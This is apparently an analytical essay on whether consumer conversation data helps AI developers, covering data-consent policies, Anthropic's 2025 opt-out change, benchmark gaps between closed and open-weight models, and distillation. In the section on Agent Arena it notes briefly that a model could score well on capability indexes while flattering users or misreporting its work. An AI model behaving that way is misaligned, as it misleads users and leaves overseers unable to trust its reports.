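OpenAI states its rules in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, and on the help page *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google's notice for the Gemini apps, updated in August 2026, covers the models behind its services, and ConductAtlas, which monitors such policies, quotes the clause on Keep Activity. That setting is on by default, according to *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026). Google states its Workspace rule in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. Meta's researchers have also trained on Meta AI conversations, using hearts from them as a reward.

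Refusing consent doesn't always keep a conversation out of training. Google may still use chats that a person sends as feedback. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* makes an exception for material submitted with the thumbs buttons. It also says Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that detect misuse. Both companies can therefore collect explicit ratings from people who have refused consent for the rest of their chats.

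The business exclusions make the number of users a poor measure of how much training data a company has. A developer that sells mainly to businesses may handle enormous traffic but be allowed to train on little of it. The excluded accounts probably also contain much of the professional work that developers most want to see.

These policies are some evidence that companies value the data, because asking for it annoys users and risks trouble with regulators. But they don't show that the value is large. The conversations already exist, so a company might keep the right to use them even if it expected only a small benefit.

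### Anthropic before and after its change of terms

Anthropic changed its policy in August 2025, so the same company can be compared before and after the change. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic previously trained only on chats from users who had opted in. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, quotes the list of data sources for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The sources were public web pages, data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data generated inside Anthropic, and data from users who had opted in.

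Under the new terms, existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide whether Anthropic could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. If users agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It said the data would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would help future models with skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning. The first reason fits the evidence that private logs are hard to replace for finding failures. The second is mostly about model capability, and neither is about learning which answers people like.

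Anthropic's models ranked near the top both before and after it changed its terms. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares scores on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In that comparison, Claude 3 Opus was the first closed model to reach the level that the open model DeepSeek V3 matched 9.8 months later, in December 2024. So Anthropic had a leading model in early 2024, about a year and a half before the change. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Claude Opus 5.5 led the same index in October 2026 with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53, although OpenAI has one of the largest stores of consumer conversations.

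A developer can evidently build a leading model without training on consumer chats by default. It is much harder to tell whether the newly available chats helped. A company already near the top can't rise far in a ranking, and it might have slipped without the new data. Anthropic also had some user data before then, including Sharma and colleagues' 500,000 rated Claude conversations, which go back to late 2024. Outsiders don't know how many users agreed, how much of their data went into training, or which model was the first trained on it.

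These rankings mainly measure capability. The closest thing to a before-and-after measure of alignment comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found a rising risk of disempowerment in rated conversations. The rise was clearest after May 2025 and began before the new terms, so the terms cannot have started it.

### Open-weight and closed models

Another way to look for an effect is to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each open-weight model to when that open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

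The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps at release ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

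Other estimates are a little larger. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an average gap of four months since January 2026, using its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so Raschka's estimate of three months may be somewhat too low.

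Open-weight developers can have user data too. Moonshot offers Kimi through its own apps and can learn from their users. It differs from Anthropic and OpenAI in this comparison because it publishes its weights. The Allen Institute for AI is a better example of a developer without a popular commercial chatbot. Its Olmo 3 did better relative to a similar Qwen model in mathematics than on AlpacaEval.

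### A ranking closer to what users want

Epoch AI describes its index as a measure of capability, and the indexes from Artificial Analysis also mostly measure capability. A model could score well on them while flattering its users or misreporting its work. Agent Arena, from the company behind Chatbot Arena, comes closer to measuring alignment in the sense of doing what users want. On long tasks that real users give to AI agents, it tracks whether users confirm success, praise the model, complain or correct it, and whether commands fail. It then estimates how much better or worse than average each model does.

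Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena but only 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, IT之家). Two weeks before that article, Willison reported that the model was second on the Intelligence Index, with 55 points.

This is roughly what one would expect if user feedback improved a model's behaviour more than its capability. In a related piece, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert considers agentic work the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate, possibly through online reinforcement learning on user feedback.

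There are also more mundane explanations. Agent Arena ranks models at particular settings, so one company could hold several of the 12 places above Kimi. Part of the score depends on a model's skill at running commands without errors. Users can also praise a wrong answer as easily here as elsewhere.

Kimi's improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, is harder to credit to users. Its overall result on Agent Arena was 5.1% above average, up from 0.9%, and its result for praise against complaints rose from 1.3% to 7.7%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement to using substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Users may have contributed something that Moonshot didn't mention, but a developer can apparently reduce complaints by training a model to do its tasks better.

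Moonshot also worked directly on factual accuracy. It collected questions designed to make a model go wrong, split the answers into separate claims and counted the false ones. The share of false claims fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test is Moonshot's own, but it concerns honesty more directly than any of the rankings, and a developer can build such a test without users.

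### Money, purchased data and distillation

Popular products bring in money as well as conversations. A company can spend that money on computing power, experienced staff and annotators, each of which could improve a model without any user data. Good models also attract users, so quality can cause popularity. Either effect would produce a correlation between popularity and quality even if user data didn't improve models.

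The effects of purchased data are particularly hard to separate from those of user data, since outsiders rarely know how much of either a company has. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked document, reportedly from the labelling company Surge AI, that listed websites gig workers should use or avoid while helping Claude learn to write better answers. Stanford CRFM also quotes Anthropic as saying it uses crowd workers to choose between answers, test safety and try to make its models fail. Claude's high rank before the change of terms may therefore owe a lot to the judgements of paid workers. Some developers also had much better access than others to Chatbot Arena's prompts.

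Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a different problem because it could let a developer benefit from another company's users without seeing their conversations. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

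Training on the outputs of another developer's model is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models.

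A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

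If the US official is right, a three-month gap is weak evidence about whether developers need private user data, because Chinese models may have gained some of the benefit of American companies' data through distillation. If distillation is a minor factor, the small gap is better evidence that a developer can do without the largest American user logs, although Moonshot would still have its own. The documents Reuters found show that developers distil, but not how much worse Kimi would be without distillation.

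### Two forecasts of a data advantage

Commentators have expected user data to decide the competition between developers since ChatGPT appeared. In Interconnects' *Closed-API vs Open-source continues*, written soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Lambert argued that OpenAI would accumulate "a huge data advantage" and that closing the gap would become an existential question for open-source alternatives. Open-source developers would also have trouble getting purchased data, because companies were paying Surge AI between about $100,000 and $1 million for datasets and few were likely to share them. Even so, Lambert was sure there would be an open-source ChatGPT within six months.

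That was roughly right if it meant a usable chatbot, since Vicuna was available by April 2023, but much too optimistic if it meant one of equal quality. On a composite of four benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT came out. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched the newer GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. The shortage of data delayed open developers but did not stop them, largely because stronger models began to supply the answers and labels that these developers couldn't afford to buy.

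Van Hautte (2024), a co-founder of the software company TechWolf, predicted in the *Fortune* article *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* that companies able to learn from their users would pull ahead before the end of 2024. Meta was about to put its Llama 3 model into apps with more than 3 billion daily users, and Van Hautte thought this could put Meta in the lead, while Mistral and Cohere might be left behind. Van Hautte reasoned that usage improves a model and a better model attracts more usage, as had happened with Google's search engine.

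Meta did not pull ahead. The model that nearly matched GPT-4o that December came from DeepSeek, which Van Hautte had not mentioned. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above Meta's new Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index in October 2026. Muse Wonder did better on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic work tasks, where 凤凰网 reports scores of 1,866 for Claude Opus 5.5, 1,857 for Muse Wonder and 1,846 for Kimi. On a standard Elo scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so all three were practically level. The forecast for Mistral and Cohere has held up better, since neither is among the leaders in these rankings, but both also had far less money than Meta or Google.

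The comparison with search may have been the weak point. Lambert noted in 2022 that people give Google the feedback it needs by clicking on a link, whereas OpenAI had to filter its users' prompts heavily and pay "a contractor army" to produce good answers. Project Lily suggests that this is still partly true. Hearts on Meta AI were not equivalent to clicks either, because users seldom left them and training on them mainly affected tone.

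Meta's failure to pull ahead does not show that user data is worthless, because a single outcome is weak evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that having much more user data raises a company's win rate against a rival by 2 percentage points on average, while all other differences, including computing and staff, shift it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company with more data would then beat a given rival only about 58% of the time, and detecting the effect reliably would take about 200 independent comparisons. There are far fewer leading developers than that, and they are not independent, because they hire one another's staff and learn from one another's models.
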